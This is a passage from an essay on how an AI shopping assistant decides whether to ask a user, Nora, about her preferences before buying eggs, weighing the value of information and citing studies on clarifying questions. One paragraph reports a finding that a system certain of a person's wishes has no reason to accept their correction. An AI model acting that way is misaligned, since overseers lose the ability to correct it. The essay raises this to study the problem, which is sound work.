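If the assistant has to buy at once, the first four rules all favor cage eggs, but they differ on whether it should ask Nora first. If a question takes 10 cents' worth of her attention, the assistant that multiplies will not ask, and the other three will. If a single answer can guide 50 trips, learning the truth is worth €25 at even odds but only about 33 cents to the assistant that multiplies.

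Real answers can be wrong, which makes the overconfident assistant's position worse. Suppose that Nora's answer would be right 95% of the time. If the assistant gives high concern even odds, her answer is worth 45 cents. If it puts the probability at 0.7%, it has no reason to ask even if asking is free, because an answer in favor of free-range eggs would raise the probability only to 12%, and the assistant would still buy cage eggs.

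The assistant may also have no reason to accept correction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that if a system is certain about what a person wants, and the person appears to make mistakes, deferring to them is never its best option. People can appear to make mistakes when they don't. Someone who can't compare hens' welfare with money, but has to choose a box of eggs anyway, may choose differently from week to week and look unreliable.

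The value of asking is also a better guide than information gain. If free-range eggs cost only 50 cents more, finding out whether Nora's concern is high or low would still provide up to one bit of information, but the assistant would buy free-range either way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two criteria on ambiguous questions. With one language model, choosing by information gain or by a similar uncertainty threshold took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions to reach about the same accuracy.

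In a simulated household, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of people's preferences. Another assistant, trained to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they spent more effort reasoning, apparently because the effort went into composing an answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request. All the users in these experiments were simulated.

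Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the assistant afterward. When corrections are easy, acting first is often better than asking. This may not hold for eggs, even though Nora can complain about a box and get a different one next week. If the assistant brings cage eggs and she says nothing, her silence could mean approval, habit or not having looked, so it is as hard to interpret as her purchases were.

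*Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that a system keep a person's options open when its estimates of their preferences conflict. For Nora, that would mean buying one box at a time instead of taking out a subscription. This protects only her options, because the effect of each box of cage eggs on the hens can't be undone.

### Answers that differ in kind

These calculations assume that Nora's answer tells the assistant something new. If the assistant asks whether buying cage eggs is wrong, she will probably repeat what she has already said. Someone who cares about hens and someone who wants approval might give that verdict equally often, so another verdict helps only if it differs in some way from the ones the assistant already has.

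Merker and colleagues have the robot tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on those. In their user study, these explanations improved what the robot learned, and improved it more when combined with the selective doubt described above. But they assume that a person who follows such a request ignores every other feature. If the assistant asks Nora to concentrate on the hens, her answer may leave out the €2. The assistant should ask her to attend to both, because it needs to know how she trades one off against the other.

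The assistant could also ask Nora which source to trust and show her what each would lead to. Ellis and Huang found that 82% of their participants delegated to the AI agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Seeing the two agents' choices side by side might have helped. Nora could compare two shopping lists for the coming month, one based on her receipts and the other on her principles, and choose between them at home, when she has time to think.

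Finally, the answer could commit Nora to later purchases. The two extreme accounts are that she cares about hens (€4.20) but errs in the shop, or that she cares little (€0.60) and gets €3.60 worth of approval from condemning cage eggs. Suppose the assistant asks her at home whether it should buy one free-range box for an extra €2. Saying yes scores 4.20 − 2 = +2.20 on the first account and 0.60 + 3.60 − 2 = +2.20 on the second. She says yes 90% of the time on both, so one box is too small a commitment to distinguish the two accounts.

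Now suppose the assistant asks about the next ten boxes, which would cost her an extra €20. If she cares, saying yes scores 42 − 20 = +22. If she wants approval, she still gets it only once, so saying yes scores 6 + 3.60 − 20 = −10.40. She will almost certainly accept in the first case and refuse in the second.

This works if she feels the pull toward cage eggs only in the shop, as she would if she reaches for the usual box out of habit. If the pull is a reluctance to spend money on animals, she may feel it at home too, and refuse whether that reluctance is a mistake or one of her values. Her refusal would then be good evidence that she won't pay, but it wouldn't show which of the two the reluctance is.
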